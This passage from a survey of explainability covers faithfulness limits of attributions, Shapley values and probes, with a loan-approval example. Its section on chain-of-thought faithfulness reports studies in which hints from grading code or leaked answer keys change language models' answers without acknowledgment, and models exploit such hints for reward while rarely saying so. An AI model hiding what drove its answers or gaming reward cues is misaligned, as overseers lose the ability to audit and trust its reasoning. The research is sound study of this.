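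Sun also evaluates explanations that link words or phrases. When a model checks a claim against a source, a name in the claim may matter only because the same name appears in the source. Separate scores for the two mentions can't show that connection, even if both scores are accurate.

### Training models to handle missing words

Another approach is to change the model by hiding random words during training, so that it learns to make predictions from incomplete texts. Texts with deleted words are then no longer out of distribution, and researchers can test the model itself without training a new one. According to Madsen and colleagues, researchers have done this with general-purpose models such as RoBERTa and GPT-2 without changing their architecture. A developer can then measure how faithful each candidate explanation is and search for the most faithful one. Texts with missing words are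 also in distribution for Steerling-8B, because it learned to write by filling in hidden tokens.

An experiment by Bastings and colleagues gives some support to the idea that attributions are better when removed words are replaced with something familiar to the network. They compared two replacements for the words that LIME removes from BERT's input. One was a marker for an unknown word, which had appeared in BERT's training on the task. The other was a marker for a hidden word, which had appeared only in its earlier general training. Averaged over all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, LIME found 83% of the planted tokens with the unknown-word marker and 78% with the hidden-word marker. In one combination the difference was much larger, at 88% and 62%. Bastings and colleagues suspect that familiarity explains the difference, but the experiment wasn't designed to isolate that cause.

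Hiding words during training solves the problem of validity but not the problem of agreement. A model trained this way can still combine words as the AND model combines late payments and debt, in which case no set of separate scores will correctly predict the effect of every deletion. The model may also learn to guess a hidden word from the words around it. If hiding "excellent" barely changes the prediction for a review, the model may have ignored the word, or it may have inferred a similar word from the rest of the review.

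Madsen and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, describe this and the other approaches mainly as unproven ideas. One challenge is keeping the extra training from lowering accuracy. The approach also requires control over training, so a lender that buys a finished model and can't retrain it still has to rely on tests that may not separate the effect of removing a feature from the effect of giving the model an unfamiliar input.

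## Can a post hoc explanation be faithful in principle?

A post hoc explanation can be completely faithful if it answers a narrow enough question about a model, but it can't be both much simpler than the model and right about everything the model does. Several theorems show that popular attribution methods can't reliably answer some of the questions people use them for, no matter how carefully they're computed.

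### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that explanations of black boxes must be wrong. If an explanation matched the black box completely, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the original. For example, if a list of five rules reproduced every decision of a lender's neural network, the lender could use the list instead. But if no simple model can reproduce all the network's decisions, any simple explanation must be wrong for some applicants. Rudin adds that an explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, so people can't trust the explanation, and therefore can't trust the black box either.

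The argument is sound for surrogates, which try to imitate the whole model. The point about the 10% is weaker, because the lender can run both models on an applicant and see whether they agree. But this doesn't show whether they agree for the same reasons, which Rudin considers the more important problem. For example, the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, the secret score for reoffending, with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through those two features.

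One answer to Rudin is that an explanation can be accurate without describing the whole model. "The model would have accepted this applicant with no late payments" applies only to that applicant, but the lender can check whether it is true by running the model once. Gradients can also be exact. Many neural networks consist of linear pieces joined together, and within one piece the gradient gives the precise effect of any change to the input.

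However, an explanation can be true and still leave out too much. Rudin shows two saliency maps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look almost the same, so they show which parts of the image the network uses but not why it prefers one label. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) compare such a map to an estate agent who says that a house's price depends on its roof and backyard but doesn't say how.

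Some philosophers argue instead that even a false explanation can help people understand a model. Physicists learn about real slopes by calculating with frictionless ones, and Fleisher treats explanations of black boxes as idealised models of this kind. Oh and Jin (2026) report in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that Sullivan also holds that falsehood alone doesn't make an idealisation worthless.

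This seems right, but a simplification only helps if it doesn't distort the answer to the question. A frictionless slope is a good model for learning about gravity but not for choosing tyres. ProPublica's linear model might summarise quite well how COMPAS scores vary between groups, but it is a poor guide to whether the COMPAS formula uses race. Physicists also know what they have left out, whereas someone who reads a list of feature scores usually doesn't. Rudin suggests calling such approximations "summaries of predictions" or "trends" instead of explanations, which would at least warn the reader.

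The danger is greater when developers choose an explanation because people like it. Lipton warns in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that developers who tune explanations to satisfy subjective demands may, deliberately or not, train a system to produce plausible but misleading ones. He compares this to hiring and university admissions, where people have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when these terms disguised racial or gender discrimination. Such explanations cannot be defended as idealisations, because the tuning does not reward them for being true of the model.

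### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and the usual version of SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the output minus the baseline output. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

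Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, the baseline income is $20,000, and two models use only income. The table shows each model's approval scores.

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 (baseline) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $35,000 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| $40,000 (applicant) | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $45,000 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Completeness forces the attribution for income to be $0.60 - 0.50 = 0.10$ in both models. But a small raise would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B. Someone who sees only the 0.10 has to answer the question "would a raise help?" the same way for both models. If they say yes with probability $t$, they are right with probability $t$ for model A and $1-t$ for model B. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would for someone who guessed without seeing the attribution.

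The general proof builds such pairs for any two kinds of behaviour near the applicant. It keeps the chosen behaviour within a small range around the applicant's value and, outside that range, continues the curve as a straight line. Tilting the line changes the average output over the baseline, and so changes the attribution to any desired number. Linearity lets the proof do this for one feature without affecting the others. If specificity and sensitivity are a test's worst success rates on models with the first and the second behaviour, then for any test that uses only the attributions,

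$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The proof assumes that the feature varies continuously, with some of the baseline outside the small range, and that the permitted models include ones with these bent lines. Ordinary neural networks easily meet the second assumption.

Because this is a worst-case result, it doesn't show that attributions mislead people about typical models. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to infer whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method performed close to chance on images. This is good evidence that the problem isn't confined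 to contrived models, at least for questions about small changes.

The theorem does not apply to every question. If a model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly. The gradient always correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change in one feature, because it doesn't depend on a distant baseline. Completeness guarantees that the scores add up to the difference between this prediction and the average one, so the theorem is no obstacle for someone who only wants to divide up that difference.

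A lender could also skip the attribution and answer the question about a raise by running the model with an income of $45,000. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to check whether a model responds to a watermark of ten pixels, with no false alarms and more than a 90% chance of detecting a real effect. Their calculation assumes that the output can't change too abruptly, and the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Still, for a question about one or two features, testing the model directly is often easier and more reliable than computing Shapley values.

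### No explanation is best everywhere

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) reach a broader but milder conclusion. They show that eight popular methods, including LIME, KernelSHAP, gradients and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the black box, but differ in which altered inputs they use and how they measure the error. They also prove that an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood of inputs must fit badly in another, unless the black box is as simple as the explanation.

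A risk score might rise by one point for each late payment up to the fifth and then stay at 5. The linear explanation "one point per late payment" is exactly right for a customer with two late payments, but for a customer with ten it gives 10 instead of 5. No straight line matches the score everywhere. Between zero and ten late payments, the line with the smallest maximum error is $1.25 + 0.5x$, which is wrong by 1.25 points at zero, five and ten.

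The proof generalises this example. Let $d$ be the largest error that the best simple model makes anywhere. Any other simple model must have an error of at least $d$ somewhere, because otherwise its largest error would be smaller than the best model's. The explanation therefore has an error of at least $d$ in any neighbourhood that includes that point.

This theorem is close to a formal version of Rudin's argument, but it also shows the argument's limits. It doesn't prove that an explanation fails in its own neighbourhood, so a person who specifies the neighbourhood in advance can still get a good answer. Bilodeau and colleagues' result is more worrying because SHAP and integrated gradients can fail at the input they are supposed to explain.

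Han and colleagues also found that the method that looks most faithful can depend on the test. They trained a neural network to predict life expectancy from data on countries, then checked how well each method identified unimportant features. When they replaced those features with zero, LIME, KernelSHAP and integrated gradients were among the best. When they added random noise instead, SmoothGrad and plain gradients did best. This may partly explain why the tests of faithfulness give conflicting results.

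*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) examines how much a person learns about a model from an explanation of one prediction. Common methods are uninformative if the person assumes little or nothing about the model, but informative if the person knows that it is simple or robust. The paper conjectures that a model can have useful explanations for every input only if it is already simple, which would mean that explanations work best for the models that are easiest to understand without them.

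*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring each feature separately can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features together, which avoids this failure.

### Shapley values for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, object to Shapley values on different grounds. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal set of features whose values guarantee that prediction, whatever values the other features take, and irrelevant otherwise. They show that even exact Shapley values can rank an irrelevant feature above all the relevant ones.

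Their example is a small decision tree with four yes-or-no features, which could represent a lender's rule for sending loan applications to a human reviewer. The lender reviews an application only if the applicant is a new customer and failed exactly one of three identity checks. Applicants who fail more than one check are rejected without review, and existing customers never need review. Suppose a new customer passes all three checks and so gets no review. The three passes alone guarantee that result, so being new is irrelevant to it.

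Take the average over all 16 combinations of features as the baseline. Three of them lead to a review, so the average output is 3/16. To find the Shapley value of being new, we reveal this applicant's features one at a time, in every order:

| When we learn that the applicant is new | Change in the chance of review |
|---|---|
| First | +3/16 |
| After one passed check | +1/4 |
| After two passed checks | +1/4 |
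| After all three passed checks | 0 |

The average is 11/64, or about 0.172. Each passed check gets −0.120, so the feature that makes no difference to this decision has the largest score.

Marques-Silva and Huang then examined all 65,534 possible rules with four yes-or-no features, excluding the two rules that always give the same answer. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. In 11.9%, a relevant feature got a score of zero. In 1.9%, the most extreme problem occurred, with an irrelevant feature outranking all the others. These percentages don't measure how often such problems occur in practice, because most of the rules are arbitrary tables that look nothing like a trained model.

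Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, show that the problem is not limited to yes-or-no classifiers by giving examples that have more than two classes and features with more than two values. They also respond to the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things, arguing that the smallest set of changes that alters a prediction never includes an irrelevant feature. In the loan example, failing one check is enough to trigger a review, without any change to the applicant's customer status.

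The second reply still has some merit. The score of 0.172 correctly reflects that new customers are more likely to be reviewed when we don't yet know all their results. It is a poor explanation of what decided this case, but a reasonable account of how this applicant's chance of review differs from the average and which facts explain the difference. Marques-Silva and Huang call Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed. Their examples don't establish that for every purpose, but they do refute the common assumption that a larger score means a feature mattered more to the decision.

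Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. Their theorem concerns continuous features, so it doesn't strictly cover a rule that a trial either applies or drops. But Marques-Silva and Huang found relevant features with scores of zero, so the inference is unsafe for yes-or-no features too.

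Minimal sets directly answer the question about a single decision, but they are hard to compute for large models and don't measure how much each feature contributed.

### Equally accurate models with different explanations

Even an exact description of a model may reflect an accident of training. In the earlier example, a lender sends a warning letter to every late payer and nobody else. Suppose one model predicts default from late payments alone and another from letters alone. They make the same prediction for every real customer, so no test on customer records can separate them. A faithful explanation would attribute the prediction to late payments for the first model and to the letter for the second. Both explanations would be correct for their models, but which one a customer receives may depend on the random seed used in training.

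*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) turns this into a theorem, which a computer proof checker has verified. It shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. A ranking is stable if equally good models get the same one, and complete if it orders every pair of features. The proof is short. If one model relies more on late payments and an equally good model relies more on letters, a faithful and complete ranking must put late payments first for one and letters first for the other, so it can't be stable.

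A lender can avoid this problem by giving up one of the three properties. It can explain only the model it uses and accept that retraining may reverse the order of the two features. Or it can average the explanations of many good models and report the features as tied, which is more stable but doesn't describe any one of the models exactly. The first option is better for a customer who wants to know why this model rejected them, but a ranking from a single model could seriously mislead a researcher who wants to know which facts about borrowers predict default.

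In *Evaluation of Rashomon Sets for Determination of Stable and Plausible Model Explanations*, Kaden, Karimi and colleagues (2026) looked for this in practice. They trained 100 very small neural networks on each of three datasets, covering diabetes, wheat seeds and adrenal tumours, and kept those with roughly average accuracy. They then computed exact Shapley values for each network and grouped those with similar feature rankings. Each dataset produced two or three groups.

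When Kaden and colleagues measured importance from the networks' weights instead, the groups changed. Agreement between the two groupings was only 0.07 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means identical groupings. The datasets are small, and the paper doesn't report which features changed places, so it shows that several explanations exist but not how much the differences would matter to a patient. They suggest giving the two or three versions to experts to discuss, which seems more honest than presenting one as the explanation.

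Rudin and colleagues point out that somebody building an interpretable model can choose from the whole Rashomon set of nearly equally accurate models, while somebody explaining a black box has to approximate one particular function, usually imperfectly.

### From the model to the world

Scientists often explain a model to learn about what it predicts, such as a disease. Oh and Jin argue that even a perfectly accurate model and a perfectly faithful explanation aren't enough for this. Accuracy measures how well the model's outputs match real outcomes, and faithfulness measures how well the explanation matches the model. Neither measures whether the model reaches its answers in the same way that the world produces the outcomes.

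They support this with three cases, each harder to detect than the last. In the first, DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the markers that label left and right. Swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were correct. But the markers had nothing to do with the disease, and the networks lost about half their performance at new hospitals.

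In the second case, the misleading cue predicts the outcome in all the available data. Suppose sick patients always lie differently on the X-ray table. A model that detects posture and a model that detects disease would then make the same predictions on every available image, so collecting more images in the same way wouldn't tell them apart. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would, but researchers would have to arrange that deliberately, and they would first need to suspect that the model was using posture.

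The third case has no misleading cue. Two models match the real process's output on every possible input, but only one follows the same steps. For example, one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another calculates $100 \times 101 / 2$. Both get 5,050, but a faithful explanation of each would describe a different procedure. If the real process is gradual accumulation, only the first explanation also describes that process, and we can't tell which one does from the programs' accuracy or the explanations' faithfulness.

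Researchers could instead build known causes into the model. Oh and Jin accept that a faithful explanation might then describe the real process, but only because the researchers supplied that knowledge. They still think explanations can suggest hypotheses, provided scientists check them against other evidence or experiments.

The argument also applies to interpretable models. The pneumonia model's graph for asthma showed exactly what the model computed, but doctors had to explain why the risk was lower.

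## Do language models' own explanations match how they reach answers?

A language model can also explain itself in words. A lender could ask one to assess an application and give its reasons, either before the decision, as a chain of thought, or after it. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so a sum worked out in a chain of thought can feed into the answer. But the model can still attend directly to the question, and it may not use what it wrote. A justification written after the answer can't have helped produce it, so at best it accurately describes how the model reached that answer.

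Ordinary training doesn't require either kind of text to match the model's computation. A language model first learns to predict human-written text, including explanations. Later training mostly rewards correct answers or responses that people like. Neither step compares the explanation with the network's activations, so training doesn't penalize a model for using one method and describing another.

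Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines which internal features lead Claude 3.5 Haiku to its answer when it adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimates the total at about 92, while another calculates that the last digit must be 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they give 95. When the researchers asked how it had got this answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing the calculations.

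Reasoning written before the answer can be just as misleading. In another test, the same model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of a large number, which it can't easily calculate. The prompt suggested that the answer was 4. The network worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and the model wrote 0.8 for the cosine as if it had calculated it. On an easier problem with a square root, the written steps matched the steps inside the network. These are single examples, and Anthropic says its method captures only a fraction of the computation, but they show that the same model's written reasoning can match its computation in one case and not in another.

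### Changing the written reasoning

If a model uses its written reasoning, changing the reasoning should change the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. In one question, 30% of a fictional population own a television, and 24% of those own at least four. The model correctly wrote that 24% of 30% is 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, the model continued from the altered text and calculated 6%, which wasn't one of the options, then chose 4.67%.

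They also cut off the reasoning after each sentence and asked for an immediate answer. On algebra problems like this one, the model's answer with no reasoning differed from its answer with the full reasoning more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, the answers differed less than 10% of the time. The model already got 82% to 96% of the science questions right without writing anything, so it had little need for written reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites later work on the same pattern, in which models often keep writing long after their answer is settled.

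Two further tests checked whether the reasoning text helps the model in ways unrelated to its meaning. Replacing the reasoning with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain why reasoning helps. Paraphrasing the reasoning barely changed accuracy, so the model probably wasn't storing information in its choice of words. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't independently observe the model's real reasoning, and that each test can rule out only one kind of failure. For example, an answer that depends on the written reasoning may also depend on something the reasoning leaves out.

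### Hints that change the answer

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations leave out things that influenced their answers. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an expert or arranging worked examples so that the correct answers followed a pattern. The cues changed the models' answers but didn't appear in the written reasoning, which gave other reasons.

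*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) applied this idea to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. The team added six types of hint to multiple-choice exam questions, including an authority's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata and an answer in a snippet of grading code. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Young (2026) describes the experiment and its results in *Lie to Me*.

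Further training with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct outcomes made the models acknowledge hints somewhat more often, but the improvement soon levelled off. When training led a model to exploit hints to earn reward, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. This isn't surprising, since the reward depended on the answer and revealing its source earned nothing extra.

Young ran a similar test on 12 reasoning models with public weights, using 498 questions. For each question, the hints suggested the same wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the second, any reasoning that contained certain keywords, such as "professor", counted as acknowledgment, and three other models judged the rest. The table leaves out a sixth type of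 hint, which only reordered the options.

| Hint | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
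| Somebody obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Measured faithfulness depends heavily on the choice of judge. If the reasoning notes the professor's view and then argues for the same answer on other grounds, the keyword method counts it as acknowledging the hint, but a stricter judge may not. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) treats the two methods as measuring different properties, mentioning a hint and depending on it, rather than as good and bad measures of the same property.

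The low figure for earlier conversations may also be partly due to chance. That hint changed only 650 of nearly 6,000 answers, while the stolen answer key changed 3,232. A model sometimes switches answers for unrelated reasons, and if it switches to the suggested one, the test counts this as a failure to acknowledge the hint. These coincidences make up a larger share of the counted switches when a hint has little real effect.

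With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, individual models acknowledged the hints at rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies judged responses differently, and DeepSeek may have updated the model in between, so neither figure is a general rate for DeepSeek-R1. Both studies did find that it often leaves out a hint that changed its answer.

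People who read only the final response learn even less. In a rough keyword search, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final responses. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young calls this suppression, but final responses are usually short summaries and may omit the hint simply because they leave out most of the reasoning. Whatever the cause, the omission hides the same information from a loan applicant who sees only the final response.

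### What a missing hint leaves open

Suppose a loan application includes a note saying that a senior colleague would approve it. The model writes that the applicant's income is high and their debts are low, then approves the loan without mentioning the note. If it would have rejected the application without the note, it fails the hint test. But it might also have rejected the application if the debts had been higher. In that case, its written reasoning correctly gave the debts as a reason for the decision but left out the note.

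Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests wrongly count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They had three small models answer the same questions many times and checked how often at least one of several chains of thought passed the test. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model's rate rose to almost 90% with 16 attempts, while the other two improved less and stayed below 50%. When the hint was in the metadata or was a pattern of black squares, extra attempts made little difference. This suggests that a model may mention some influences in some of its answers and others in almost none. The higher rates are less reassuring for someone who reads only one answer.

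A hint can also influence the answer through the written reasoning. According to *Thought Branches* (2025), it might make the model write one badly flawed step, or it might slightly bias many steps that each look reasonable. In the second case, the answer does follow from the written steps, and a reader can check whether they are sound but can't learn why the model wrote those steps and not others.

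Whether an omission matters therefore depends on what the reader needs to know. In the loan experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues, the written reasons may have correctly included debt, but they left out religion, the factor a regulator looking for religious discrimination would have needed to see.

### Predicting answers to related questions

An accurate explanation of how a model decides should help people predict its other decisions. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) built a test on this idea in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They turned records from seven datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon resign. Eighteen models answered the questions and explained their answers, sometimes giving the explanation first. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available at the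 start of 2026.

Five other language models then acted as observers. Each saw a question, the first model's answer and a second question that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. The observer predicted the first model's answer to the second question, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

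$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, they gain 6 of a possible 20 points, for a score of 30%. All 18 models had positive scores, ranging from 11% to 37%. The explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The results were similar when observers read chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

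Some explanations also misled all five observers in the test. These made up about 15% of explanations from the smallest model, 7.7% from GPT-5.2 and 6.4% from Claude Opus 4.5. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It drove on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. Explanations were least useful on such moral dilemmas, with an average gain of 6%, and most useful on diabetes, with 43%.

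To test whether the models were using knowledge of themselves, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The gain fell in every family, for instance from 35.9% to 31.7% for GPT-5 models. The researchers take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. But the other models' explanations still achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, so another capable model could have guessed most of what helped the observers from the question and the answer.

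An explanation can also help people predict a model's answers without correctly describing how the model computes them. Someone who believed that Claude 3.5 Haiku carries the 1 when it adds 37 and 59 would correctly predict that it answers 96, but would be wrong about how it gets there.

Mayne and colleagues think their test will stay useful longer than hint tests, which can't measure anything in a model that ignores hints. They quote Anthropic, which admitted in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated tests of whether reasoning is faithful. In Young's study, though, hints still changed 20% to 45% of answers, depending on the model.

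### Do larger models explain themselves more faithfully?

Lanham and colleagues found the opposite. On seven of their eight sets of questions, written reasoning changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. They suspected that the larger model could more often work out the answer without written reasoning.

Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, tested models on a task they couldn't do without writing. The letters A to D start in four boxes, and the model tracks them through a series of swaps, writing out the new arrangement after each one. For example, the order might be B, A, C, D after the first swap, but Xin changes the written line to C, A, B, D. If the next instruction is to swap boxes 3 and 4, a model that relies on the text will write C, A, D, B, while one that has kept track internally will write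 B, A, D, C.

The smallest Qwen3 models, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave the final answer that followed from the altered line 16% to 18% of the time, and those with 14 billion did so 97% to 100% of the time. Part of the difference arises because small models lose track of the letters even when no line is altered. But on problems where a model's own steps had been correct before the altered line, the rate still rose from about 40% to nearly 100% as model size increased. Without written steps, no model did better than chance on problems with four or more swaps.

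The two results are compatible if models rely on written reasoning when they need it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the reasoning's influence to the task's difficulty. More capable models need to write less down, so a task that requires written reasoning could stop requiring it as models improve. Xin's largest model is small by the standards of 2026, so the experiment doesn't show which tasks the best current models can do without writing. A loan decision differs from the swapping task because a model can usually reach a yes or a no without any particular written step.

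A model can rely on the text of its explanation without disclosing everything that influenced its answer, and larger models don't seem to disclose more. Young found almost no relationship between a model's size and how often it acknowledged hints. Two models with 32 billion parameters had acknowledgment rates of 56.3% and 81.0%, which suggests that the training method matters more than size.

Size has a clearer effect when researchers ask a model what would change its answer. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models tried to edit an input so that their own answer would change, and each doubling in size raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points. In the observer test by Mayne and colleagues, explanations also became more useful as the Qwen3 models grew, but the leading commercial models showed no clear trend. Size may therefore help mainly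 by making weak models competent at explaining anything at all.

Some of the conflict comes from the measures. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) compared several of them on two models, one of which was known to disclose hints more often. Measures based on gradients and answer uncertainty ranked the two models as expected, but a measure of how much the answer shifts when the reasoning is removed ranked them in reverse. Lanham and colleagues used a similar measure to compare model sizes, so their result for large models is better evidence of a reduced need for written reasoning than of less honest descriptions of the models' reasoning.

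### Training models to explain themselves

Since ordinary training doesn't reward faithful explanations, developers could add a reward for them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, did this in four steps:

1. The model answers a question that includes a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the same question without it.
2. A second model reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it.
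3. If the prediction is wrong, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state how the cue affected it, until the second model predicts correctly.
4. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely.

The method discourages the model from hiding its reliance on cues, but not from relying on them. It raised the second model's score by 35 points on a scale that rewards both detecting a cue's influence and avoiding false alarms. The benefit didn't extend to cues against an answer rather than for one. When the pairs of questions differed in more ordinary ways, such as the substance involved, accuracy rose by only 2 points. Larger models were no more faithful before training, but they improved more.

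The gap between 35 points and 2 suggests that models can learn to report a familiar kind of influence without getting much better at explaining themselves in general. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore looked for training examples in real conversations. Their system finds a model doing something unexpected, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 misread a short random-number program in 26 of 30 attempts, giving its range as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11. The program named its two inputs "max" and "min" but didn't use them as a maximum and a minimum. When the system renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

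Karvonen and colleagues trained models on thousands of such results to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit would change their behaviour. The models improved substantially, even on conversations from a different source and on hint tests not used in training. But anyone with an edit in mind can make it and run the model again. A written explanation would be more useful because it could point to a cause nobody had thought to test. Training models to write such explanations gave mixed results.

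## Do explanations drawn from a network's internals match its computation?

Two networks can reach the same answers in different ways, and tests of inputs and outputs alone cannot distinguish them. Their activations would differ, though, and anyone with access to a network can record every activation exactly, change any of them and run the rest of the network from there. An explanation drawn from the activations could therefore describe the computation itself. Mechanistic interpretability, the field that Barez and colleagues survey, aims to produce such explanations.

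An explanation drawn from a network's internals is still post hoc. Madsen and colleagues object that nothing in ordinary training makes a network's activations match the labels a researcher later gives them. Researchers also have to reduce an enormous number of activations to something a person can read, which can lose or distort information.

### Information a network contains and information it uses

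A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from the activations at one layer. Suppose a bank wants to know whether its language model registers an applicant's religion. It can collect the activations $h$ for applications where it knows the religion, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat y = g(w\cdot h + b)$$

gives the right answer, where $g$ turns the total into a probability. If the probe is right about 95% of new applications, the activations contain the information. But later layers may never use it. The probe may also rely on something correlated with religion, such as the applicant's name, and a flexible enough probe can work out the property for itself from activations that don't represent it in any useful sense.

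Barez and colleagues describe a check for excessive flexibility, which is to train the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. If it reaches 95% on religion but 90% on the random labels, most of its success comes from the probe and not from the network. A different check, amnesic probing, removes the probe's direction from the activations:

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h\cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

Removing the component of $h = (3, 4)$ along $w = (1, 0)$ leaves $(0, 4)$. If the model's decisions change afterwards, the bank has evidence that the model was using the information. If they don't change, the model may still have a second copy of it elsewhere.

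Activation patching tests use more directly. A researcher runs the model on two applications that differ only in religion, then runs the first again with one component's activation replaced by its value from the second. If $M$ is how strongly the model prefers "approve" to "reject", the component's effect is

$$M(x) - M(x \text{ with the component's activation replaced})$$

This is leave-one-out ablation applied inside the network, so it too shows no effect when either of two components could produce the output alone. Setting an activation to zero may also put the network in a state it never reached in training, as deleting pixels can, which is a good reason to use the activation from a similar input instead.

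Researchers can find the circuit for a behaviour by patching many components and the connections between them. Testing the connections individually takes one run per connection, so a faster method uses gradients to estimate all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass. Like other gradient methods, it can miss interactions. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, and researchers rarely find one that is small, necessary and sufficient.

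### Sparse autoencoders

Knowing that an attention head matters doesn't reveal what it passes on. Single neurons are hard to label because each tends to respond to several unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by supposing that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. ("Feature" here means something the network represents internally, not a column in a table.)

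A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to recover those directions. It turns an activation $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $z$, nearly all zero, and then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, the columns of $D$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(Wh + c), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b$$

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimises

$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

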